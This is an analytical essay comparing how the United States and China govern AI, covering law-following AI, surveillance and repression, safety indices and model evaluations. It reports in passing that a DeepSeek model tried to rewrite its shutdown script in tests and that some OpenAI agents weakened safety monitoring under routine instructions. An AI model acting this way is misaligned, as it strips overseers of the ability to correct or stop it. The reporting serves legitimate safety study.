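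O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by secretly stopping the medicine that protects the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages. If an AI warden did the same thing, there might be nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only a "person" and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore keep AI systems out of such jobs until someone had shown that the systems reliably follow the law, much as the FBI generally will not hire convicted felons. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter article by O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), adds that the systems must obey the law even when their users tell them not to.

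Someone would still have to decide what the law is. An AI system could predict how a court would rule, but many limits on the president never come before a court. Prediction would also be hardest in the most important disputes. In March 2026, for example, a system ordered to enforce the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic would have had to predict whether courts would consider the measures retaliation, and two federal courts later disagreed about that. If the system accepted the president's reading of the law, the president could remove this check on his power with a memo from a loyal lawyer, but if it relied on its own reading, it could overrule an elected government.

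Giving one judge the power to change the behaviour of every government AI system at once is also dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges, drawn at random from around the country, should decide such cases. That would help, but the law also permits many things that a decent official might refuse to do. If Amodei is right that the government could lawfully record every public conversation, a law-following system would do it when asked.

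No one knows how to guarantee that an AI system will follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods often fail, and some of OpenAI's agents have already treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal and technical sides of the proposal, and finds a parallel for the legal side in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that are not legal persons. The technical side looks harder, because a system that behaved lawfully in every test might still help with a coup.

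Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, is more pessimistic. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power to which the categories of legal and illegal do not apply, and that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" to it as democracies. But AI systems run on chips in buildings that somebody owns, and courts and police can still reach the owner, even though a program cannot be meaningfully punished. The argument would be much stronger if AI systems could copy themselves to places that no government controlled.

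### Lawful AI under the Party

In China, an AI system that obeyed every law would mostly strengthen the Party. O'Keefe and colleagues base the legitimacy of their proposal on how a republic makes law, with elected legislators and independent judges. China's constitution calls the Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and the country's rules on generative AI forbid content that incites subversion. A law-abiding Chinese model would therefore refuse to help anyone organise an opposition.

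Chinese leaders can also change the law when it gets in their way. In March 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Americans could remove theirs only with a vote of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and approval from three-quarters of the states. An AI system bound by the constitution of the country it served would have accepted Xi's third term in 2023 but would refuse to help Trump win a third election.

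Law-following AI could still protect Chinese citizens from lower officials. In 2022, customers of several failing rural banks in Henan province wanted to travel there to protest. Officials reportedly barred them from travelling by turning their COVID health codes red (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026). A health-code system built to follow the law might have rejected the change. China's central leaders might welcome such a system, since it would help them control distant provinces.

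Following the law strictly could also prevent a beneficial rebellion. Less than a month after Mao Zedong died in 1976, his successor, Hua Guofeng, had the leadership's guards arrest Mao's widow and three of her allies, later known as the Gang of Four. Hua had no proper legal authority to order the arrests, and guards who could act only on a lawful warrant might have refused. The arrests opened the way for the economic reforms that followed.

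### What police AI did to Chinese protests

The best statistical evidence on AI and repression predates chatbots. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials control unrest, and whether police contracts help the companies that make the technology. They used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

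After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial-recognition software, mostly in the next quarter, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it. Whether the software worked is harder to tell, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, since some conditions make protests more likely whatever equipment the police own. When those conditions occurred, places where the police had already built up more AI had less unrest than places where they had less. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the effect probably came from police use and not from local wealth or modernity.

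Police forces that bought more AI later hired fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small, early example of what worries O'Keefe and colleagues, because a force with fewer officers has fewer people who might refuse an order.

The contracts also made the companies more inventive. Within two years of its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The companies became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, spending on repression seems to have funded innovation, although economists have often expected autocracy to stifle it. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which AI quells dissent and spending on that AI boosts innovation.

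The records of unrest come from news reports, so if police forces with more AI also censor local news more effectively, some of the apparent calm could be unreported unrest. The results still suggest that even the limited AI of the 2010s made protest harder, though Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

### Similar tools in democracies

Democratic governments use AI surveillance too. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems at ten stages, from the first idea to present use. They found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, such as merged government databases and human checks that exist mainly on paper. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

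| System | Where | Purpose | A problem that Sania and colleagues describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Vague reasons for searches make audits useless |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion and few rules |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | More false alarms about foreigners in testing |
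| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Choosing military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each check |
| IJOP | Xinjiang, China | Policing | Explicitly targets Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments by face | Police used it to detain protesters |

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a Chinese system that links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and continuously monitors for signs of instability. But Sania and colleagues cite investigations that found that simple rules, rather than machine learning, determined who was detained. Mass detention in Xinjiang was therefore possible without very advanced AI, but it needed a great many willing police officers and camp guards, whom more capable machines could replace.

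The American surveillance system escapes control because nobody is clearly in charge of it. Flock has cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police forces. Federal agencies have obtained data through informal arrangements that bypass state law. In Xinjiang, the security authorities run the surveillance system themselves and face little outside oversight.

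These findings undermine any claim that American institutions reliably keep authoritarian features out of AI. They are much weaker evidence of how well institutions limit the harm, because Sania and colleagues left countervailing safeguards for later study. The researchers report that officials in Amsterdam dismantled SlimmeCheck after audits found bias, the only confirmed shutdown among the six systems, while IJOP continued to spread. In 2025, Austin, Texas, and Evanston, Illinois, ended their contracts with Flock after public opposition.

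### The arithmetic of false alarms

Autocrats may get less from AI surveillance than they hope. Any system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold for labeling someone a risk. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a low threshold catches and angers innocent people, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are plotting against the government, and it judges 99% of both plotters and innocent people correctly. It will probably catch at least nine of the plotters, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people flagged will be a plotter. Citizens also learn to avoid suspicion by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and local officials adjust the data to please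 their superiors. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments therefore swing between harsh control and sudden relaxation, as China did when it abandoned its COVID lockdowns.

They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", even with better AI, but this claims too much. If a second test were also 99% accurate and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 100 and still catch nearly all the plotters. A third such test would leave about one. Human investigators are too slow to examine 10,000 people closely, but advanced AI could read all their messages in an afternoon. In practice the tests would share some mistakes, since a harmless person who reads banned books may look suspicious every time. Perfect surveillance would therefore remain impossible, but an autocrat could tolerate some errors.

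Iran shows that a government can also survive when surveillance fails. Its cameras did not make women obey the dress code or stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died. The government needed men who were willing to fire on crowds, but a robotic army would remove that need, even if the government predicted poorly who would protest.

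### If one country's rule became permanent

Dictatorships have often softened after a dictator's death, as China's did after Mao's. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could preserve a ruler's goals for an extremely long time. A ruler could store them in digital systems that do not age and keep many copies to check against one another for errors. The character of each country's government would then matter for much longer than one leader's lifetime.

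Life under permanent Party rule might be fairly comfortable. Leaders who couldn't be overthrown would have less to fear from critics, so they might allow more speech and limit AI policing to stopping violence. Very capable AI might also help them plan the economy without blunders like the Great Leap Forward. But authoritarian governments have seldom relaxed their control just because they felt secure, and free speech is worth less to people who can't use it to change anything.

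An estimate of average welfare can also be high even if a few people are treated terribly. Uyghurs and Tibetans would make up a tiny share of a very large future population, particularly if the Party had forced them to assimilate, so their suffering would barely lower the average. Anyone who thinks people have rights however few they are will judge such a future much more harshly.

The more serious worry is that moral progress would stop. Over the past three centuries, many societies have come to care more about enslaved people, women, ethnic minorities and, to some extent, animals. Reformers usually started as an unpopular minority and needed time and freedom to persuade others. People today probably hold some moral views that their descendants would find appalling. An open society might discover these mistakes, while a permanent government that controlled public debate might never correct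 them. If the future is very long, this loss could matter far more than any difference in comfort.

Chinese history counts against giving the credit to Western culture, as some people who make this argument do. In the fifth century BC, the philosopher Mozi argued for impartial concern for everyone. In 1950 the Communist Party's marriage law banned forced marriage and let either spouse seek a divorce, twenty years before Italy allowed divorce. Taiwan's experience suggests that institutions matter more than culture. It shares much of China's cultural heritage but became a democracy in the 1990s, and in 2019 it was the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex marriage, after campaigners won a case in its constitutional court.

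An American-led future might not be open either. If the cheapest way to run an economy is with copies of one AI system that all share the same goals, the variety of aims among today's workers and companies could disappear, whichever country starts the process. Pluralism can also protect cruelty, since breakaway groups with enormous computing power might set up societies under their own rules, with nobody able to intervene. The belief that some people deserve to suffer for ever has deep roots in the West, and a permanent order that acted on it would be far worse than one that only stopped improving.

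These are good reasons to fear either outcome, but weaker reasons to think the two are equally bad, because an open society could still notice such dangers and argue about them. That advantage depends on the United States remaining an open society, which it would not be after a successful power grab.

### More to lose, and more people to defend it

China could reach permanent autocracy without a coup. Its leaders already command the army, the courts and the press, so they would only have to keep control while machines gradually replaced the people who might disobey. An American who wanted the same power would have to take it from others. Congress, judges, state governors with their own National Guard units, rival developers, and millions of soldiers and civil servants could all resist. Some of these checks have weakened badly since 2025 but remain in place.

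Americans also have more freedom to lose, which matters a great deal to them, but the better steward is the country less likely to end up as a permanent dictatorship. Suppose, purely for illustration, that powerful AI had an 80% chance of making autocracy permanent in China and a 30% chance of creating a permanent autocracy in the United States. The United States would still be the safer choice on this count. China would be safer only if the American risk were almost as high as the Chinese one, or if an American dictator would be much worse than the Party.

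An American dictator might be worse. Anyone who seized power in the United States would have to break the country's most basic rules, and would then face millions of people who remembered life without a dictator. Such a person would probably be unusually ruthless and have good reason to fear revenge. China's leaders have inherited a working system and have long experience of running it. But someone who used AI to take sole control of the Party might be just as ruthless, and would have far fewer opponents.

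The American advantage lasts only as long as the government depends on people who could refuse to take part in a coup. South Korea's soldiers knew on the night of 3 December 2024 that they had to choose whether to enforce martial law, but Americans might never face such a moment. The government could automate the army and the civil service over ten years to save money, with the approval of Congress and the courts and without anyone intending a coup. A later president who did intend one would then need the cooperation of few people.

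## Whether the difference shows in what developers do

If courts, elections and a free press make people more careful with AI, American developers should already be testing their models more thoroughly than Chinese ones, letting more outsiders check the results and showing restraint more often. Several organisations now measure such practices, and American companies do better on average on most of the measures. But companies in the same country differ enormously, and politics is only one possible reason for the gap between the two countries.

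### Nine report cards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute, an American non-profit, collected evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew. An F counts as 0 and an A+ as 4.3. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six area scores.

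| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
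| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. Of the 56 ways to pick three of these eight companies, only three give an average as low as the Chinese one, so a gap this large would turn up about 5% of the time if nationality had nothing to do with the scores. That is some evidence of a national difference, though it doesn't show what causes it. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's company, is almost twice the gap between the two national averages.

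The Chinese companies did worst in the areas where the experts needed documents to grade them. All three got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside review of those tests. Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms, which includes tests of how models behave, and both scored higher than Meta and xAI in that area. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little.

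DeepSeek may be a company of the second kind. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* reports that the company tested its models for frontier risks but kept the results to itself, and links such secrecy to Beijing's caution about AI risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests included cyberattacks and self-replication. If this is right, part of DeepSeek's low grade reflects China's political system, but through its effect on what companies publish rather than on how careful they are. The secrecy is still a problem, because outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good.

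The institute wants stricter AI laws. Its president, Max Tegmark, blames poor grades on a lack of regulation, as Fortune (2025) reported when the previous edition came out. The institute may therefore be inclined to grade everyone harshly, but that would lower all the scores more than it would change their order. A few indicators could affect the order. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, against building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. They also get credit for reporting to the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

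The institute tried to correct for this by giving the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, and one of the seven, Zeng Yi, works in Beijing. The index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the rules they work under rather than to any leadership of their own. On that reading, China's institutions do affect what companies do, by requiring a minimum that some would otherwise skip.

### Testing the models themselves

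Other evaluators test models instead of documents. One is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model refused most of the openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a piece of software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones. It was also harder to hijack than other models whose weights anyone can download.

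Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models with their outer safeguards switched off. K3's safeguards were therefore weaker than those of the American models, but its lower capability also made it less dangerous without them.

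The test of GLM-5.2's safeguards compared American and Chinese models under somewhat different conditions. CAISI used the American models through cloud services, with the developers' filters running. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers from downloaded weights, without any filters that Z.ai or DeepSeek might add to their own services. Such filters can greatly affect the results. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation behind the AI Safety in China newsletter, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% with them.

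CAISI's method may thus overstate what Z.ai's ordinary customers can do with the model. It is a fair test of what a criminal who downloads the weights can do, and may even understate it, because the criminal can also remove the model's refusal behavior, which CAISI left in place.

CAISI also belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared cost and popularity as well as security, and scored models on how often they agreed with Communist Party talking points (CAISI, 2025). Cost, popularity and agreement with talking points have little to do with catastrophe. A reader who distrusted CAISI for these reasons would want a second opinion from an evaluator with no interest in making American companies look good.

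Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests models from 15 developers for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. It combines a model's dangerous abilities and the strength of its safeguards into a single index, so a very capable model can score as low-risk if it reliably refuses dangerous requests. The first report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covered the year to autumn 2025. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models spiked early and then declined.

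Concordia works closely with Chinese developers and has to stay on good terms with Chinese officials, so it had little to gain from this ranking, which makes the ranking more believable. Its later updates are less reassuring about developers in general. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

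Chinese state bodies also test models and sometimes find them risky. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in 2025 and judged two high-risk and nine medium-risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models for deception, self-replication and the ability to do AI research. But the laboratory also builds models that compete with those it tests. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of China's main AI conference, there is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand to see a rival's model before release.

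American evaluators also depend on companies' consent, but several companies have given it. In February and March 2026 METR, a research non-profit in California, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could go rogue. The companies could ask for redactions, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says whether anything important to its conclusions was missing. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). No Chinese developer is known to have let independent evaluators examine its internal use of AI, though one American developer, xAI, did not take part in METR's assessment.

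### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, partly by having people attack them to find weaknesses.

Two months later China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which the Carnegie Endowment describes as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing laboratories, universities and think tanks, not an inspectorate. In July 2025 companies signed a new version of the commitments at a session CnAISDA convened. Five of them had not signed the first version. The new version includes a commitment to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", which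 Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They want regulators to go further and make developers say in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger which precautions.

Signing such promises did not make safety a priority. Graylin talked to Chinese developers at the conference in July 2026 and found that they generally treated safety as a matter of complying with the rules and were largely unconcerned about loss of control. In August ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) says the unit grew out of a data team, and much of the work the article describes is preparing training data.

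DeepSeek has gone further than most developers. It commissioned Concordia's test, and Concordia published the results on 25 November, including the embarrassing one about the shutdown script, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It now decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights, and it tests a model without outside filters before releasing the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) describes three levels in the policy.

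1. At L1, a model is weaker in the relevant area than the best one anyone can already download. DeepSeek may release it after ordinary safety tests.
2. At L2, it matches or beats the best downloadable model but not the best closed ones. Release needs further analysis, precautions and the approval of an ethics committee.
3. At L3, it matches or beats the best closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

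The levels are relative, so they will rise as competitors release stronger models. A model that would be L3 today could be L1 in two years without becoming less dangerous. However, DeepSeek also refers to fixed red lines that Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory drew up. The committee has at least seven members, all from the company's management and staff, though it can invite outside experts. In these respects the policy resembles those of American companies, which the Future of Life Institute criticises for setting thresholds they can't measure and for letting executives overrule safety staff.

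Chinese developers have also begun to release weights in stages. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models and have no plans to drop the requirement. A two-week delay gives defenders time to patch some software, but it does not prevent misuse afterwards, since nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

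The caution that Z.ai and DeepSeek showed in 2026 came mostly from the companies, since Beijing does not seem to have ordered it. Graham Webster infers in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Tech Policy Press) that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

### OpenAI's pauses and xAI's F

American developers took the most costly precautions of 2026. On 7 August OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed large gains in coding and hacking, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped all training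 and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

No American statute required these pauses. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, as 刘 notes. No Chinese developer is known to have stopped a training run for safety, though one might have done so without announcing it.

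Months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now said they would stop only if competitors did. OpenAI then paused anyway, doing more than it had promised, so published policies are evidently a poor guide to conduct.

xAI works under the same courts, newspapers and state laws as Anthropic. The index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and it fell from fourth place to seventh in half a year. American institutions clearly allow a developer to be careful, and to say so publicly, but they did not make xAI careful.

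### Other explanations for the gap

Chinese models trail American ones, and a developer has less reason to test for dangers that its models are too weak to pose, but the lag is too short to explain most of DeepSeek's delay in publishing a policy that links safeguards to dangerous abilities. Anthropic published its first such policy in September 2023, and DeepSeek published its own 39 months later. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro only about eight months behind the best American models, and UK AISI found that the best downloadable model in June was four to seven months behind in hacking. Weaker ability probably doesn't explain most of the difference in the safeguard tests either, because one of the American models CAISI used, Claude Opus 4.6, was about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2.

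Chinese developers told Graylin that American chip restrictions leave them with too little computing power for thorough safety tests. They have a reason to say this, because they want the restrictions lifted, but the claim is plausible for the tests that need the most computing power. A chip shortage doesn't explain why a company has no whistleblowing policy, and xAI scored below Z.ai despite having some of the largest datacentres in the world.

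Open release explains more. The three companies at the top of the index keep their best models closed, which lets them filter requests and ban users. All three Chinese companies release weights, as does Mistral, and Meta did so for years. History and commerce had much to do with this choice. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories started by building on Meta's Llama. Graylin thinks commercial reasons for openness now matter more than political ones, and laboratory leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their weights. However, a developer can test a model thoroughly and still release its weights. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a criminal could do with it.

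Founders also influence what developers do. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety, and the American constitution does not explain why Musk made different choices at xAI. Chinese companies differ from one another as well. For instance, Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

The last explanation is market pressure. Chinese chatbots earn little at home, so their makers increasingly depend on foreign customers, who may ask for evidence of safety. The four risks in DeepSeek's policy almost exactly match the four in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. DeepSeek may have wanted to keep its European users. If so, a European rule changed a Chinese company's conduct without any change in China's political system.

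### Two countries and six explanations

The United States and China differ in political system, stage of development, computing power, openness, company culture and markets. Any of these six differences, alone or in combination, could explain a gap in what their developers do, which makes 63 possible explanations (2⁶ − 1). Comparing only these two countries cannot show which explanation is right, and more data on them would only measure the gap more precisely.

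The causes are also hard to separate. Washington restricts chip sales partly because China is a rival one-party state, so China's chip shortage is partly a result of its political system. A researcher who adjusted for computing power would remove that part of the system's effect. Both countries keep changing, too. In June DeepSeek got an F for its safety framework because it had not published one, but it had done so by December.

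Comparing developers within each country helps test how much political institutions explain, because those developers share a government. Anthropic and xAI behave differently under the same government, so institutions can't be the whole explanation, but they may still contribute. Comparisons with other countries are more useful for testing whether they do.

Mistral operates under independent courts, a free press and the European Union's AI Act, the most demanding AI law in any democracy, yet it came last in the institute's assessment. This is the best single piece of evidence against the view that institutions strongly affect what developers do. It isn't conclusive, because Mistral is small, trails the leading developers and releases its models' weights. The European Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, after the institute had gathered its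 evidence.

Singapore is nearly the reverse. One party has governed it since 1959 and the press is compliant, though its courts are efficient and it has little corruption. Its government has taken the technical side of AI safety seriously. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the Singapore AI Safety Institute's survey of safety research, has a steering committee that includes Tegmark, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Brian Tse of Concordia. Evidently a government can support such work even if it doesn't fear losing the next election. But Singapore has no company at the frontier, and its national language models are adapted from other developers' models.

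Taiwan would be the ideal comparison if it had a leading AI developer, since it shares much of China's culture but is a democracy. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, but no Taiwanese developer builds a model comparable to Claude or DeepSeek, and its government-backed language model, TAIDE, was built on Meta's Llama. Taiwan therefore offers no evidence of how a Chinese-speaking democracy would supervise the developer of such a model.

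The evidence so far suggests that political institutions affect how much outside scrutiny developers allow more than how careful they are. American companies let METR inspect their internal use of AI and announced their own pauses, while Chinese companies have tended to keep such things private, apparently with their government's encouragement. DeepSeek's decision to commission and release Concordia's test is an exception, which will be important if other Chinese developers do the same.

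### What would count as evidence

An evaluator could run the same tests on models from an American and a Chinese company that have similar budgets and both release weights. If the American model still had much better safeguards, that would weaken open release and money as explanations and strengthen the case for institutions or culture. If the difference disappeared, most of the gap CAISI measured in 2026 probably came from the decision to release weights.

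If Chinese developers start to adopt each new American precaution about eight months after it appears, with no change in how China is governed, then the gap was mostly due to American developers' head start. If their models match American ones but they still refuse to let outsiders examine their internal systems, that would support the view that institutions explain the gap. So would an order from Beijing to withdraw a report like Concordia's.

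California's SB 53 offers a cleaner test of one American institution. If the state's attorney general sued xAI under the law and the company then began serious testing, while Mistral and other laggards outside the law's reach did not, the law would deserve much of the credit. If xAI paid the fine and still didn't test seriously, the law would have failed to change how the company tests.

The hardest test for China will come when DeepSeek builds a model that reaches L3 under its own policy. It would then have to choose between safety and the open releases that made it famous. Keeping the weights private and publishing the reasons would be strong evidence that a developer under a party-state can publicly restrain itself. Releasing the weights without showing any margin of safety would count against DeepSeek's policy, but not yet against China's political system, because American companies have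 also abandoned inconvenient promises.

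## Whether a lead for the better-governed country makes the world safer

Nearly four in five people live outside both the United States and China. The fifth premise holds that an American lead would make the whole world safer, so it is largely about them. They can't vote in American elections and few will ever bring a case before an American judge, so American institutions protect them mostly indirectly, if at all.

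### What a foreigner can claim in court

American courts protect foreigners who have property or business in the country. Ralls and Hesai, both Chinese-owned, each persuaded the D.C. Circuit that the government owed them a hearing. Foreigners abroad have much less protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. In 2020 it held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A constitutional amendment against AI surveillance, which Amodei has suggested, would therefore probably not protect foreigners abroad unless its drafters explicitly included them.

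Judges are especially reluctant to help foreigners whom the American military has harmed abroad. In 2012 a drone strike in Yemen killed two men, one of them an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. Their relatives sued, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2017 because it considered the choice of targets a matter for the president and Congress. Judge Janice Rogers Brown accepted that precedent required the dismissal, but called congressional oversight "a joke" in a separate opinion.

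Foreign victims of an industrial accident have a better chance in court, though not necessarily in an American one. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Union Carbide, an American company, owned most of the business that ran the plant. A judge in New York sent the victims' claims to India's courts, and the company settled there in 1989 for $470 million. People harmed abroad by an American AI system might also have to sue in their own country and then collect the money from a company in the United States.

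China's Administrative Litigation Law gives foreigners the same right as citizens to sue a government agency, unless their own country restricts Chinese litigants. Neither group can sue over defence or foreign affairs. Suing China abroad achieves little. In March 2025 a US federal judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri more than $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic, and Beijing rejected the judgment. The United States also claims immunity when sued in foreign courts.

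The legal difference between the two countries is greatest for foreigners who live in one of them. In December 2018, nine days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the US government's request, China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. It released them in September 2021, on the day the executive went free. No Chinese judge was likely to release them against the leadership's wishes. But neither country's courts offer a Nigerian in Nigeria much protection against dangers of AI such as a cyberattack or a war.

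### Restraint without a legal duty

A country may still treat foreigners well when no law requires it to. The closest precedent for a large lead in AI is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States had already used two atomic bombs on Japanese cities. It did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, although some prominent people proposed it. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the American arsenal was small at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

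American foreign aid has also been generous but easy to reverse. In 2003 President George W. Bush started an HIV programme that American officials credit with saving about 25 million lives, mostly in Africa. None of the patients had a legal right to the medicine. In January 2025 President Trump froze most foreign aid, and clinics in several countries closed within days.

China has used less military force abroad than the United States in recent decades. It has not fought a large war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, whereas the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the UN Security Council's approval. From September 2025, American forces attacked boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific that the administration accused of carrying drugs. The attacks killed more than 80 people in three months, and no judge examined the evidence against them beforehand.

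China's record may owe as much to weakness as to restraint, because for most of that time its armed forces could not have fought a distant war. It has become more forceful as it has grown stronger, and it has never renounced the use of force against Taiwan. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of its claims in the South China Sea, but its coastguard has since used water cannon on Philippine boats there. The United States also rejected an international ruling in 1986, when the International Court of Justice found that it had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua.

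Domestic institutions have sometimes helped foreigners indirectly. In 1973 Congress cut off money for the bombing of Cambodia. In 2004 American journalists published photographs of soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and courts-martial later convicted several of the soldiers. A foreigner mistreated by the Chinese army could expect no such help from Chinese legislators or reporters. But Congress acted in 1973 only after years of bombing, and a lead in AI might be decisive sooner than that.

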